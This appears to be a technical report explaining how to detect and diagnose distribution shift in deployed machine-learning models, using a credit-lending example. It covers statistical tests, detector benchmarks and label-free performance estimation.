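# Diagnosing distribution shift in deployed machine-learning models from data, predictions and explanations

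## What is distribution shift, and what can be measured after deployment?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a machine-learning model and the data people later apply it to. A supervised model, the common kind, uses past cases with known outcomes to fit a rule that predicts the outcome of a new case from its description. The rule is trustworthy only to the extent that new cases resemble the old ones. Populations and economies change and measuring instruments wear out, so a model that did well in testing can lose accuracy even though nobody has changed the software.

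Suppose a lender uses a model to decide on loan applications. Each applicant is one row of a table, with columns such as income, debts, age and length of credit history. These columns are the features, or inputs, and together they are called X. The outcome, or label, Y is 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 if the borrower repays. The model estimates each applicant's probability of default from the features, and the lender approves applicants whose estimate is below some limit. The definitions below also apply to images and text, but most of the evidence on diagnosing shifts comes from tables like this one and may not hold for other kinds of data.

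### How the joint distribution can change

The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every combination of features and outcome. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define a shift as any difference between the joint distribution in training and the one in use. Researchers who work on data streams, where cases arrive one after another, usually say "drift". Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, define drift similarly, as a difference between the joint distributions at two points in time. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, give an equivalent definition, in which drift exists exactly when data and time are statistically dependent. For example, there is drift if the date on an application helps at all to predict its contents or its outcome.

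Nobody has these distributions in hand. A monitoring team has two samples: reference data, which represent normal conditions, and new data from use.

Probability theory allows two ways of splitting the joint distribution:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) · P(X) = P(X|Y) · P(Y)

In the product P(Y|X) · P(X), P(X) describes who applies, and P(Y|X) describes how often applicants with given features default. In the product P(X|Y) · P(Y), P(Y) describes how common default is, and P(X|Y) describes the features of defaulters and repayers. The standard kinds of shift differ in which of these factors change and which stay fixed.

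In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose the lender advertises to students, and the share of applicants with short credit histories rises from 20 to 60 per cent, while applicants with the same features default as often as before. If the model errs on 5 per cent of applicants with long histories and 15 per cent of those with short ones, its overall error rises from 7 to 11 per cent, even though neither the model nor either group has changed. If the two error rates were swapped, the same campaign would lower the overall error from 13 to 9 per cent. Covariate shift therefore need not raise error, as Oda (2026) observes in *What Changed?*.

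In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. Suppose a fraud ring starts applying to the lender. The fraudsters look just like earlier defaulters, and they double the default rate among applicants from 10 to 20 per cent. Suppose also that 40 per cent of defaulters and 10 per cent of repayers have moved house in the past year. Before the ring appeared, recent movers made up 13 per cent of applicants, and 31 per cent of them defaulted. Afterwards they make up 16 per cent, and half of them default. The change in P(Y) has therefore changed both P(X) and P(Y|X). González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, explain that P(X) has to change because otherwise the features would have the same distribution among defaulters as among repayers, and no model could learn to separate them.

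In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes. For example, interest rates rise on variable-rate loans, and applicants with the same incomes and debts as last year's now default more often, though the pool of applicants may look the same. For problems in which the features cause the label, Moreno-Torres and colleagues restrict the term to cases where P(X) stays constant. Webb and colleagues call that case "pure" concept shift and prefer a broad definition that covers any change in P(Y|X). This report uses the broad definition, under which the kinds of shift can overlap. The fraud ring produces a label shift, but also a concept shift, since the default rate among recent movers rose from 31 to 50 per cent. "Label shift" is the more informative name in this case because it implies that only the base rate has changed, so a lender who knew the new rate could correct the model's estimates with Bayes' rule and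 change nothing else.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues also tie covariate shift to problems where the features cause the label, and label shift to problems where the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. Webb and colleagues doubt the value of this condition because real tasks mix the two directions. Lending mixes them, since income affects repayment, while an intention to defraud comes before the application and shapes it.

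Different kinds of shift can also occur together. A recession changes who applies to the lender and makes each applicant riskier. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought such combined shifts were rarer than the others and so hard that they considered them "impossible to solve". It is hard to believe that they are rarer in credit. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, calls covariate shift and label shift arguably the most popular assumptions, partly because they are easy to compute with, and notes the criticism that neither is enough on its own for common tasks.

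A second pair of terms, "real" and "virtual" drift, causes more confusion than it prevents because sources define the terms differently. In the usage that Webb and colleagues record, real drift is a change in P(Y|X), and virtual drift is any change in P(X), whether or not P(Y|X) also changes. Oda reserves "virtual" for a change in P(X) that leaves P(Y|X) intact. *Inferring Concept Drift Without Labeled Data*, a report from Cloudera's Fast Forward Labs, is narrower still and counts a change in the inputs as virtual only if it does not affect the model's learned decision boundary. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) defines both terms through P(X|Y). Stępka and Stefanowski (2025), in *Explaining Concept Drift through the Evolution of Group Counterfactuals*, start with the usual sense of "real" and later swap the two terms. The student campaign would be virtual drift under Oda's definition and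 quite possibly real drift under Fast Forward Labs'. From here on, "real drift" means concept shift. It is safer to avoid "virtual" and write "covariate shift" or "a change in P(X)", whichever applies.

### Why labels come late or never

Distribution shift would be much easier to diagnose if the lender learned every outcome immediately, because it could then count the model's mistakes. But a borrower may make months of payments before defaulting, and the label does not exist until then. *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example from online retail, where a shop that predicts which customers will leave must wait a set period, perhaps a month or a year, before it knows who left. Any check that relies on labels has to wait for them. Oda found that late labels delayed the discovery of a changed P(Y|X) by exactly as long as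 the labels themselves were delayed.

Other labels never arrive. A lender eventually learns whether the applicants it accepted have repaid, but never whether those it rejected would have (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024, *Fighting Sampling Bias*). *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) describes a German bank that recorded 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. The bank has no outcomes for the other 5,780 applicants, whom it judged most likely to default.

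The labels that arrive therefore describe a favourable selection. Kozodoi and colleagues warn that a test on accepted applicants overstates how well a model would do on everyone who applies. More data of the same sort does not solve this problem. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) constructs a population of cases with identical features in which outcomes are visible for only a quarter, half of them 0 and half 1. A model that always predicts 0 and a model that always predicts 1 are then equally accurate on the visible cases. If every hidden outcome is 0, the model that predicts 0 is wrong on 12.5 per cent of the population and the model that predicts 1 is wrong on 87.5 per cent. If every hidden outcome is 1, these error rates are reversed. The example is extreme because it puts no limit on how far the hidden outcomes may differ from the visible ones. Mansouri then imposes such a limit, which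 has to come from outside the data.

The lender gets every application promptly, and creditors keep even the ones they reject. A team can also use the model's predictions and anything else it can compute from the applications and predictions. This indirect evidence is useful but limited. Tasche (2023) notes in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* that joint distributions with the same distribution of inputs are indistinguishable without labels. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) accordingly limits detection without labels to shifts that involve P(X), so a concept shift that leaves the distribution of applicants unchanged goes undetected. A detected change in P(X) also doesn't show which kind of shift occurred. Under the assumptions of Tasche's 2023 paper, data alone cannot separate covariate shift from label shift. For example, a rise in the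 number of recent movers is as consistent with a change in the lender's advertising as with a fraud ring.

### Four separate questions

Hinder and colleagues separate the questions of whether and when drift occurs, how severe it is, where it lies and what exactly happened. They define severity as the size of the change in the data, but a large change may not harm a model. A slightly different division is therefore more useful to someone responsible for a deployed model.

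The question of whether something has changed concerns only the two samples, and the answer can be yes even when the difference is too small to matter.

We can describe where the distribution has changed by naming features or a region of the input space, such as a certain type of applicant. Webb and colleagues give the example of a new form of fraud, which changes P(Y|X) for the cases it affects but leaves other forms of fraud unchanged. If a credit bureau rescales its score, every application changes at once, so it is more useful to name the feature than a region. Similarly, a worn sensor corrupts every reading in the industrial settings that Hinder and colleagues consider.

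Does it harm performance? Let R be the model's expected loss, for instance its error rate. A shift is harmful if

R(new data) − R(reference data) > ε

where ε is a tolerance that somebody has to state. The student campaign added four percentage points of error, which is harmful at a tolerance of two points and acceptable at five. Harm is also relative to the model. Hinder and colleagues call the connection between a model's loss and real drift "rather vague" and heavily dependent on the type of model and the setting, so the same shift can ruin one model and spare another.

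Moreno-Torres and colleagues insist on separating the causes of shift from its kinds. Biased selection of training cases and an environment that changes over time are both causes, and either can produce more than one kind of shift. Leest and colleagues give the example of a web shop that uses customers' age and recent page visits to predict which of them will leave. In one scenario, the shop runs a campaign aimed at young people, so the ages of its customers shift but the model remains valid. In the other, a competitor runs the campaign, the shop's young customers visit fewer pages and leave, and the model's rule no longer holds. Both events change the features, so a monitor that watches only the features cannot tell them apart, but an employee who has heard about the competitor's campaign can.

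The right remedy depends on what has changed and for how long. Oda recommends retraining when P(Y|X) has changed. When only P(X) has changed, retraining can waste labels, and it is better to reweight the data, recalibrate the model or collect more cases. If the reference data contain hardly any applicants like the new ones, Oda would not say whether the relation between features and outcome has changed, because there is too little to compare it with. For a brief disturbance, Leest and colleagues suggest switching temporarily to a simpler model.

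### Three layers of evidence and two ways to compare

Stępka and Stefanowski sort the evidence into a data layer, a model layer and an explanation layer. This division is useful well beyond their method if each layer is defined by its inputs.

The data layer uses the applications, and their labels where available, but not the model. The model layer uses the model's outputs: its predictions, its confidence in them, and its disagreement with another model. The explanation layer uses explanations of those outputs. One common form is feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to a single prediction. For example, high debts might account for six points of an applicant's estimated risk. Shapley values are attributions that average a feature's added contribution over all orders of revealing the features. A counterfactual explanation is instead a small change to the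 input that would change the prediction, such as a reduction in debt that would turn a refusal into an approval.

Interpreting a change in any of these requires knowing which two things are being compared. In a frozen-model comparison, the lender applies one unchanged model to the reference data and to the new data. Because the model is constant, any difference in its predictions beyond sampling noise comes from the inputs. The same holds for explanation shift, the difference between the distributions of a frozen model's explanations on the two samples, provided the explanation method is also constant. Predictions and explanations may present a change in the inputs in a more useful form, but the comparison uses no new labels, so they add no information about who has defaulted since.

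In a retrained-model comparison, the lender fits a second model to newer labelled data and compares it with the old one, typically on the same set of applicants. Because the second model is trained on new labels, the comparison can provide information about a changed P(Y|X) that a frozen model cannot, even if only predictions or counterfactuals are compared. However, the lender has to wait for those labels, which come only from accepted applicants. The two models can also differ for reasons unrelated to any shift, such as which cases happened to be chosen for training.

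| | Frozen-model comparison | Retrained-model comparison |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | The model | The applicants on whom the models are compared |
| What differs | The data: reference or new | The model: old or retrained |
| Model layer | One model's predictions on two samples | Two models' predictions on the same applicants |
| Explanation layer | One model's explanations on two samples | Explanations of two different models |
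| New labels | None | Enter through training |

Stępka and Stefanowski consider only models that have been retrained. Their model layer measures how far the predictions of the old and the adapted model differ, and their explanation layer compares counterfactuals from before and after the adaptation. Their data layer also needs labels, because it uses the average of each feature within each class. They argue that the layers together can distinguish a group of cases that has moved in feature space from a group whose label has changed. But they need labelled new data at every step, so their argument does not apply to a lender who has only last week's applications.

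## What can the input data show?

Monitoring can start with the input data. Most methods for comparing inputs follow the four steps set out in a survey by Hinder and colleagues: collect reference data and new data, summarise each sample, measure how far the summaries differ, and decide whether chance could explain the difference. The choice of summary matters because a method cannot detect a change in anything its summary leaves out.

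### Comparing one feature

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two samples of a single numerical feature. Take the incomes of 500 applicants from the reference data and 500 from last week. For every possible income x, work out the share F(x) of applicants in each sample who earn x or less. The KS distance is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max over x of |F_reference(x) − F_new(x)|

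If 40 per cent of the reference applicants and 30 per cent of the new ones earn at most €25,000, and the gap is no larger at any other income, then D is 0.10. For large samples from the same continuous distribution, the probability of a gap this large depends on the sample sizes but not on the shape of the distribution. The test can therefore convert D into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the distribution had not changed.

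Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the shares of cases that fall into bins, so it also works for features without a natural order, such as occupation. Let p and q be the shares in a bin for the reference data and the new data, and m their average. Then

JS = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

where each sum runs over all bins. The result is 0 for identical shares and 1 for samples that have no bin in common. The student campaign, which raised the share of short credit histories from 20 to 60 per cent, gives about 0.12. (Some software reports the square root, about 0.35 here, as the Jensen–Shannon distance.) The divergence depends on how the team draws the bins. It also has no built-in limit above which a difference counts as real, so the team has to choose one.

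The KS test does have such a limit, which depends heavily on the amount of data. For two samples of n cases each, the critical distance at the 5 per cent level is about 1.36 × √(2/n), which is 0.086 when n is 500 and 0.0086 when n is 50,000. Suppose the measured distance is 0.02. For a normally distributed feature, this corresponds to a shift in the mean of about 0.05 standard deviations, or €1,000 if the standard deviation of income is €20,000. With 500 applicants in each sample, this distance is not significant, since chance alone typically produces gaps of around 0.05. With 50,000, it is significant, with a p-value of about four in a billion.

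The change in income is the same in both cases. A tiny p-value therefore means that the lender has enough data to rule out chance, and a large one may only mean that the lender has too little data. It is better to report D next to the p-value and to decide in advance how large a distance is worth investigating.

### Testing many features

A lender with 50 features could run 50 KS tests. If nothing has changed and the features are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5 per cent level is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 per cent. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so a feature counts as changed only if its p-value is below 0.001. This holds the chance of any false alarm to 5 per cent, but it raises the critical distance for two samples of 500 from 0.086 to 0.123, so the lender will miss more real shifts.

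Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni and is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/50, the next with 0.05/49 and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the features it flags. It sorts the p-values, finds the highest rank k at which the p-value is no larger than k × 0.05/50, and flags all features up to that rank. It suits a team that wants a list of features to inspect and can tolerate a few wrong entries, although its guarantee requires that the tests be independent or positively related in a suitable way. For an alarm that stops automatic lending, Bonferroni or Holm is the safer choice.

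These corrections account for repeated testing over time only if the team includes the repeated tests in its count. A single test run daily at the 5 per cent level produces about 18 false alarms a year when the data distribution has not changed.

Hinder and colleagues simulated the effect of adding irrelevant features, using samples of 250 cases and 500 repetitions. As the number of irrelevant features grew, the smallest Kolmogorov-Smirnov p-value in unchanged samples fell, so those samples looked increasingly like shifted ones. They advise against testing each feature separately when the data have many features and false alarms would be a serious problem.

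Testing each feature separately also misses changes in how features relate to each other, and no correction can fix this. Suppose high earners used to have the highest debts and now low earners do, but the overall distributions of income and debt haven't changed. A test on income or debt alone would compare two identical distributions and miss the shift. When Hinder and colleagues simulated shifts that affected only the correlation between two features, the KS test performed close to chance.

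### Comparing all features together

Bins do not extend well to many features. Ten bins for each of ten features make ten billion cells, nearly all of them empty. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids bins by measuring how similar applicants are to one another. It uses a kernel, a function k that in its common form gives 1 for two identical applicants and nearly 0 for two very different ones. With k averaged over pairs of applicants,

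MMD² = (average k within the reference data) + (average k within the new data) − 2 × (average k between the two)

If both samples come from the same distribution, applicants resemble those in the other sample about as much as those in their own, and the result is near zero. Average similarities of 0.50 within each sample and 0.45 between them would give 0.50 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.10.

To find out whether 0.10 is large, the team can run a permutation test. They pool all the applicants, then repeatedly split them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recompute MMD² for each split. Hinder and colleagues used 2,500 repetitions. If 25 of 2,500 splits give an MMD² of 0.10 or more, the p-value is about 0.01. The same procedure can give a p-value for Jensen–Shannon divergence.

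MMD can detect changed correlations, but the result depends on the kernel and on the scale of the features. Income in euros would outweigh the number of dependants unless the team rescaled both. Irrelevant features cause a different problem for MMD than for the KS test. In the simulation, adding them made real shifts harder to detect but did not change the MMD p-values for unchanged samples.

Another approach uses an autoencoder, a model that compresses each case into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. The team trains it on the reference data and tracks its reconstruction error, the difference between the original and rebuilt cases. If debts used to rise with income, an autoencoder may learn to rebuild both from one number, and it will do badly on new applicants for whom this relation no longer holds. But the data can shift without raising the error. An autoencoder that rebuilds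 short and long credit histories equally well would have the same average error before and after the student campaign. For this reason, Hinder and colleagues advise against using this family of methods for monitoring. They tested several related methods that score how unusual each case is, and most did well only when the shift was comparatively strong.

The classifier two-sample test treats the comparison as a prediction problem. The team labels every reference case 0 and every new case 1, trains a classifier on part of the pooled data, and uses it to score the rest. If the classifier can tell new cases from reference cases in the held-out data, the distributions differ. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen new case scores higher than a randomly chosen reference case, with ties counting as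 half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. In the student campaign, length of credit history alone gives an AUC of 0.70. The income shift of 0.05 standard deviations gives only 0.514. Having more applicants would not raise that value, but it would make the lender surer that the true value is above 0.5.

This classifier is separate from the lender's own model, so its result still counts as evidence from the data layer. The same test works on feature attributions. An AUC near 0.5 means only that this classifier found no difference. In simulations by Hinder and colleagues, logistic regression beat a random forest, a combination of many decision trees, when a whole cloud of points moved sideways. It did no better than guessing when only a correlation changed, because no straight boundary separates the two samples in that case. Of the four classifiers they tried,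 nearest-neighbour did best on one of the correlation shifts and worst on the sideways movement. They recommend choosing the method based on what is known about the data.

All these tests also depend on where one sample ends and the other begins. If the student campaign started in the middle of the week that the lender treats as new, half of the "new" data predate the campaign. The tests can also miss a brief disturbance. If the data change from A to B and back to A, and the lender splits them halfway through B, both samples contain the same mixture and no two-sample test can tell them apart.

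### How detectors perform on real data

Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024), in *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, looked for methods that never need labels. Of the 61 publications they found, ten described a suitable detector in enough detail to reproduce it. They tested seven of these detectors on 11 real data streams of 4,000 to 829,201 cases. Five streams contain measurements of insects' wing beats, ordered by temperature to create shifts. The others include electricity, weather and poker data.

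Only one insect stream has both known shift times and stable periods between them, which are needed to recognise a false alarm. It has 52,848 cases, 33 features and five abrupt shifts. Lukats and colleagues scored the detectors on it by the mean time ratio, which is the average time between false alarms divided by the average detection delay, multiplied by the share of shifts detected. The table gives the best result for each detector, with times measured in cases.

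| Detector | What it compares | Shifts missed, of 5 | Delay | Time between false alarms | Mean time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | Classifier's ability to separate old from new | 3 | 92 | 20,664 | 104.6 |
| BNDM | Each feature's distribution | 0 | 146 | 4,927 | 33.7 |
| SPLL | Likelihood under a model of the reference data | 1 | 133 | 5,185 | 31.2 |
| CSDDM | Distributions within clusters | 0 | 220 | 2,328 | 10.6 |
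| OCDD | Share of outliers | 1 | 340 | 3,348 | 7.9 |
| IBDD | Mean squared deviation | 2 | 211 | 2,451 | 7.0 |
| UDetect | Average standard deviation | 1 | 248 | 1,446 | 4.7 |

D3, a classifier two-sample test, ranks first by a wide margin because it raised so few false alarms, even though it missed three of the five shifts. A lender that must not miss a shift would prefer BNDM, which detected all five, although it tests features separately and so cannot detect changed correlations. These results come from the best of many settings for each detector, which the researchers could identify only because they knew when the shifts happened. A lender would have to choose settings without knowing this. Sample size was among the most influential settings, and poor choices led some detectors to raise no alarms or to raise them at regular intervals. In further tests on artificial data with a seasonal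 cycle, the settings that did badly often used samples that covered less than a full cycle. A lender could make the same mistake by comparing December with June.

For the other ten streams, Lukats and colleagues had to judge the detectors indirectly. They paired each one with a classifier that learned continuously from labels and restarted from scratch after every alarm, then measured the classifier's accuracy. This measure favours detectors that raise many alarms. IBDD had the highest accuracy on five of the 11 streams, despite its poor ratio in the table. Dividing the gain in accuracy by the number of alarms favours detectors that raise few, and on that measure D3 and SPLL were each best on four streams. Lukats and colleagues suggest these two as a first choice when little is known about the shift. The evidence for any ranking is thin, since it rests on one stream with usable dates and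 two measures with opposite biases.

Images have far more dimensions than these streams. In *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection From Deep Learning Representations in Real-Time*, Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues (2025) consider many label-free detectors too inaccurate or too slow for such data in production, though they were presenting a competing method. A common solution is to compare the numbers that a neural network computes from each image just before its final classification step. This evidence belongs partly to the data layer and partly to the model layer.

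Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested shift detectors on aerial photographs. They trained three networks on one collection of images and applied them to two others, using only the scene types that the collections shared. Accuracy fell in every case. ResNet-18's fell from 98.2 to 84.4 per cent on one of the new collections, and ViT-B/16's from 98.8 to 91.5. They then ran eight detectors from two open-source libraries, including the KS test, MMD and Jensen–Shannon distance, on windows of 16, 32 or 64 shifted images.

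Larger windows generally led to more detections. With ResNet-18, the Cramér–von Mises test, a relative of the KS test that adds up squared gaps along the whole range, did well even with 16 images. A detector based on Hellinger distance, another comparison of binned shares, did badly with small windows and improved with larger ones. But the same detector could do well with one network or collection and worse with another, so a window size that works in one setting may not work in the next. The detection rate counts only windows that had shifted, so a detector that flagged every window would score 100 per cent. The shifts were also large, since the new images came from entirely different collections, so the results don't show that 16 examples are enough to detect a subtler shift, such as the effect of a changing economy on loan applications.

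Almansour and Tonguz also tried six methods that check each image separately. With ResNet-18, their AUCs were between 0.71 and 0.77. When set to catch 95 per cent of the shifted images, they wrongly flagged at least 83 per cent of the normal ones.

### Where and how the inputs changed

The lender cannot tell from an alarm alone whether students or pensioners account for the change. Drift localisation is the search for the part of the input space where the distribution differs. The classifier that separates old from new cases can help because it estimates the probability that each applicant is new. If the two samples are equally large, that probability should be 0.5 wherever nothing has changed. In the student campaign, it is 0.75 for applicants with short histories and 0.33 for those with long ones. Both groups count as changed, even if the number of applicants with long histories stays the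 same, because the method compares shares, and when one group's share rises, the other's must fall.

A change can also be local. If one broker's clients remain a tenth of applicants and only their incomes rise, the probability departs from 0.5 only for those clients. Hinder and colleagues mark a case as affected when a permutation test shows that the departure is larger than expected by chance.

Localisation needs more data than detection because it relies on the cases in each small region. Hinder and colleagues compared three localisation methods in a simulation in their survey. Dividing the space into boxes was barely better than guessing, and counting each case's old and new neighbours rarely reached an AUC of 0.6. A random forest was nearly perfect with enough data if the shift ran along individual features, but its performance dropped sharply when they rotated the data so that the shift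 involved combinations of features.

Somebody still has to work out what the affected cases have in common. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023), in *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift*, propose explaining the classifier itself. Bayes' rule shows why this is reasonable:

P(features | new) / P(features) = P(new | features) / P(new)

The left side describes how the new data differ from the pooled data. On the right side, only P(new | features) depends on the features, and this is the probability the classifier estimates. Any method for explaining classifiers can therefore describe the shift. Permutation importance, for example, shuffles the values of one feature and measures how much worse the classifier becomes at telling old from new. A counterfactual explanation shows how an old case would have to change for the classifier to label it new. In one illustration, a zoo replaces its red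 foxes with grey ones, and the explanation of a webcam picture of a red fox is a similar picture of a grey fox.

To test whether feature importance identifies the features that shifted, they altered between one and five features partway through streams of 1,000 cases and trained models to estimate when each case was observed. When they moved one feature by three standard deviations, permutation importance from a random forest ranked it above all the others every time, an AUC of 1.00. With five such features the AUC fell to 0.67, probably because one shifted feature is enough to tell old cases from new ones and the other four add little. A feature with low importance may therefore also have shifted, so a separate KS test on each feature is a useful check.

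Sometimes an operator only needs to know which feature has changed. In a simulated water network with two faulty pressure sensors, a version of the method that updates as data arrive identified both sensors after some delay. In other cases, the operator also needs to know how the feature changed, as when a lender learns that "income" has changed.

Kulinski and Inouye (2023), in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, describe the change as a movement. A transport map is a rule T that moves every reference case to a new position, so that the moved sample resembles the new data. The simplest rule adds the difference between the two means:

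T(x) = x + (mean of new data − mean of reference data)

If average income rises from €30,000 to €32,000 and average debt from €10,000 to €13,000, the map moves an applicant with an income of €25,000 and debts of €8,000 to an income of €27,000 and debts of €11,000.

With hundreds of features, this produces a list too long to read. Kulinski and Inouye therefore propose sparse maps, which move cases along at most k features. In their practical version, these are the k features whose means differ most. Averages can also hide opposite movements. If debts rise by €4,000 for the younger half of applicants and fall by €4,000 for the older half, the mean stays the same. A cluster map sorts the cases into k groups and moves each group by its own amount, so with two groups it can represent both changes. Among the maps of the permitted kind, they look for the one that minimises

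average squared distance moved + λ × remaining mismatch with the new data

where λ sets how much a close match matters. A larger k allows a closer match but makes the explanation harder to understand.

Many maps can turn one sample into the other, and a preference for short movements is an assumption about which map is the most sensible. The map also does not follow individuals, since this year's applicants are mostly different people from last year's. Suppose that in the student campaign every long credit history lasts ten years and every short one lasts one year. The average falls from 8.2 to 4.6 years, so the mean-shift map subtracts 3.6 years from every history and gives applicants with short histories an impossible minus 2.6 years. A map that can move each case separately could match the new data exactly by cutting half of the ten-year histories to one year, although no applicant's history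 was actually shortened. In this case the lender would learn more from seeing that the share of short histories rose from 20 to 60 per cent.

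## What can predictions and confidence show?

The lender's model reduces each applicant's features to one number, the estimated probability of default. A team can monitor that number with any test for a single feature, which avoids testing 50 features at once. The team also gets fewer alarms from shifts in features that hardly influence the model.

### Tests on the distribution of predictions

The simplest check compares the model's predictions on the reference data with its predictions on the new data. *STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier work by Žliobaitė, who applied the KS test, the rank-sum test and the t-test to a classifier's probabilities or final decisions. The reference sample can stay fixed or move forward with the data. A moving reference can hide a slow decline, because the test compares each month only with the one before it.

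This comparison can miss a change in the inputs. If students and older applicants receive the same mix of risk estimates, the student campaign does not change the distribution of predictions, even if the model is much less accurate for students.

Predictions become more informative if the lender is willing to assume a kind of shift. Suppose the model flags 60 per cent of future defaulters and 10 per cent of future repayers. At a default rate of 10 per cent, it flags 15 per cent of all applicants. If that share rises to 20 per cent and the lender assumes label shift, the new default rate π has to satisfy

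0.6π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.20

which gives π = 0.20. The lender has then measured the effect of the fraud ring without a single new label. The result may be wrong if the rise came from an advertising campaign instead.

Cerqueira and colleagues train a second model, the student, to imitate the deployed model's predictions on the training data, and then track how often it fails to match them on new data. They reason that a shift will disturb the agreement between the two models. On 19 data streams, the method was competitive with other detectors and more conservative. Both models see only the inputs, so a rise in mismatches means that the student is seeing unfamiliar inputs, and the deployed model may still be right about them.

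### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the class it predicts. An applicant with an estimated default probability of 0.1 is a predicted repayer with confidence 0.9. The model is calibrated if these probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 90 per cent of predictions made with confidence 0.9 are right. The average confidence then estimates accuracy. For three predictions with confidences 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the estimate is

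(0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 ≈ 0.77

Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* that, under certain assumptions, this estimate is unbiased and approaches the true accuracy as the sample grows. They also derive confidence intervals. If outcomes are independent, the 95 per cent interval for 1,000 applicants with the same mix of confidences is the estimate plus or minus about 2.5 percentage points.

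The same idea works for other measures. For example, a lender can never observe what share of refused applicants would have defaulted, but it can estimate that share by averaging their predicted default probabilities. This estimate depends on the model being calibrated for refused applicants, which the lender cannot check without their outcomes.

Calibration can fail even when P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose the model ignores the length of credit history and gives every applicant a 7 per cent chance of default. The true rates are 5 per cent for long histories and 15 per cent for short ones. When 20 per cent of histories are short, the overall default rate is 7 per cent, so the model is calibrated and its average confidence matches its accuracy at 93 per cent. After the student campaign, 60 per cent of histories are short and 11 per cent of applicants default. Accuracy falls to 89 per cent,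 but average confidence stays at 93 per cent. If the model had predicted each group's true rate, its average confidence would also have fallen to 89 per cent. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) describes loss of calibration under covariate shift as a frequent problem.

Importance weighting can repair this estimate. It gives each labelled reference case a weight equal to the density of its features in the new data divided by their density in the reference data. In the campaign, short histories get a weight of 60/20 = 3 and long ones 40/80 = 0.5, and the weighted error is

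0.2 × 3 × 15% + 0.8 × 0.5 × 5% = 11%

Importance weighting requires reference cases of every kind that appears in the new data. It also requires that P(Y|X) stay the same. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this assumption as common among methods for estimating performance without labels. If a rise in interest rates made the same applicants riskier, neither importance weighting nor average confidence would detect the change.

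Other estimators relax part of this dependence. Difference of confidences, described in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023), allows for a model that is always somewhat overconfident. It assumes that the gap between confidence and accuracy stays constant. If confidence on the reference data is 95 per cent and accuracy is 90, a fall in confidence to 91 gives an estimated accuracy of 86. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that a shift amplifies the biases in a model's own outputs, so it combines those outputs with predictions from an external foundation model to produce stand-in labels. MOVAL, a tool from *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), reduced the error of accuracy estimates by 36.4 per cent compared with existing methods. Its developers say it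 can inform safe deployment but not guarantee it.

No performance estimator can handle every possible shift. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed if the new distribution may differ arbitrarily from the old one. Even within covariate shift, Kivimäki and colleagues found that no estimator was consistently best. In their experiments on synthetic data, average confidence often beat more complex estimators, but the ranking depended heavily on the case.

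### Detecting harm without new labels

A monitor can warn of harm without estimating the model's accuracy exactly. It may be enough to recognise the cases on which the model is likely to fail and notice when they become more common. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict the first model's error from the features. They expect this to be easier than predicting the outcome if the errors are concentrated in certain groups. The second model can predict the size of errors poorly, as long as it mostly ranks large errors above small ones.

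The method uses labelled reference data to choose a threshold above which the estimator flags a case. Suppose the model has a high error on 12 per cent of reference applicants, and the estimator correctly flags 9 per cent of all applicants and wrongly flags another 1 per cent. In the new data it flags 18 per cent. If wrong flags still make up at most 1 per cent of applicants, the model now has a high error on at least 17 per cent. The method subtracts margins for sampling error and raises an alarm if the result exceeds 12 per cent plus a tolerance. A more sensitive version compares the 17 per cent with the 9 per cent correctly flagged in the reference data.

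The guarantee keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm at or below a level the team chooses, however long monitoring continues. It needs no labels from deployment, but it relies on the assumption that wrong flags do not become more common. Amoukou and colleagues do not claim that this assumption always holds exactly, though they found only small violations in realistic settings. The assumption could fail if the economy improved and applicants in a previously unpredictable group all began to repay. The guarantee does not cover missed shifts, which include any concept shift that leaves the distribution of features unchanged.

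Amoukou and colleagues tested the sensitive version on four tabular datasets. They removed most of one group from the training data and gradually reintroduced it in the deployment data. This setup suits a method that looks for weak groups. The detector caught 83 per cent of harmful shifts, and 11 per cent of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors caught 67 per cent, and 41 per cent of its alarms were false.

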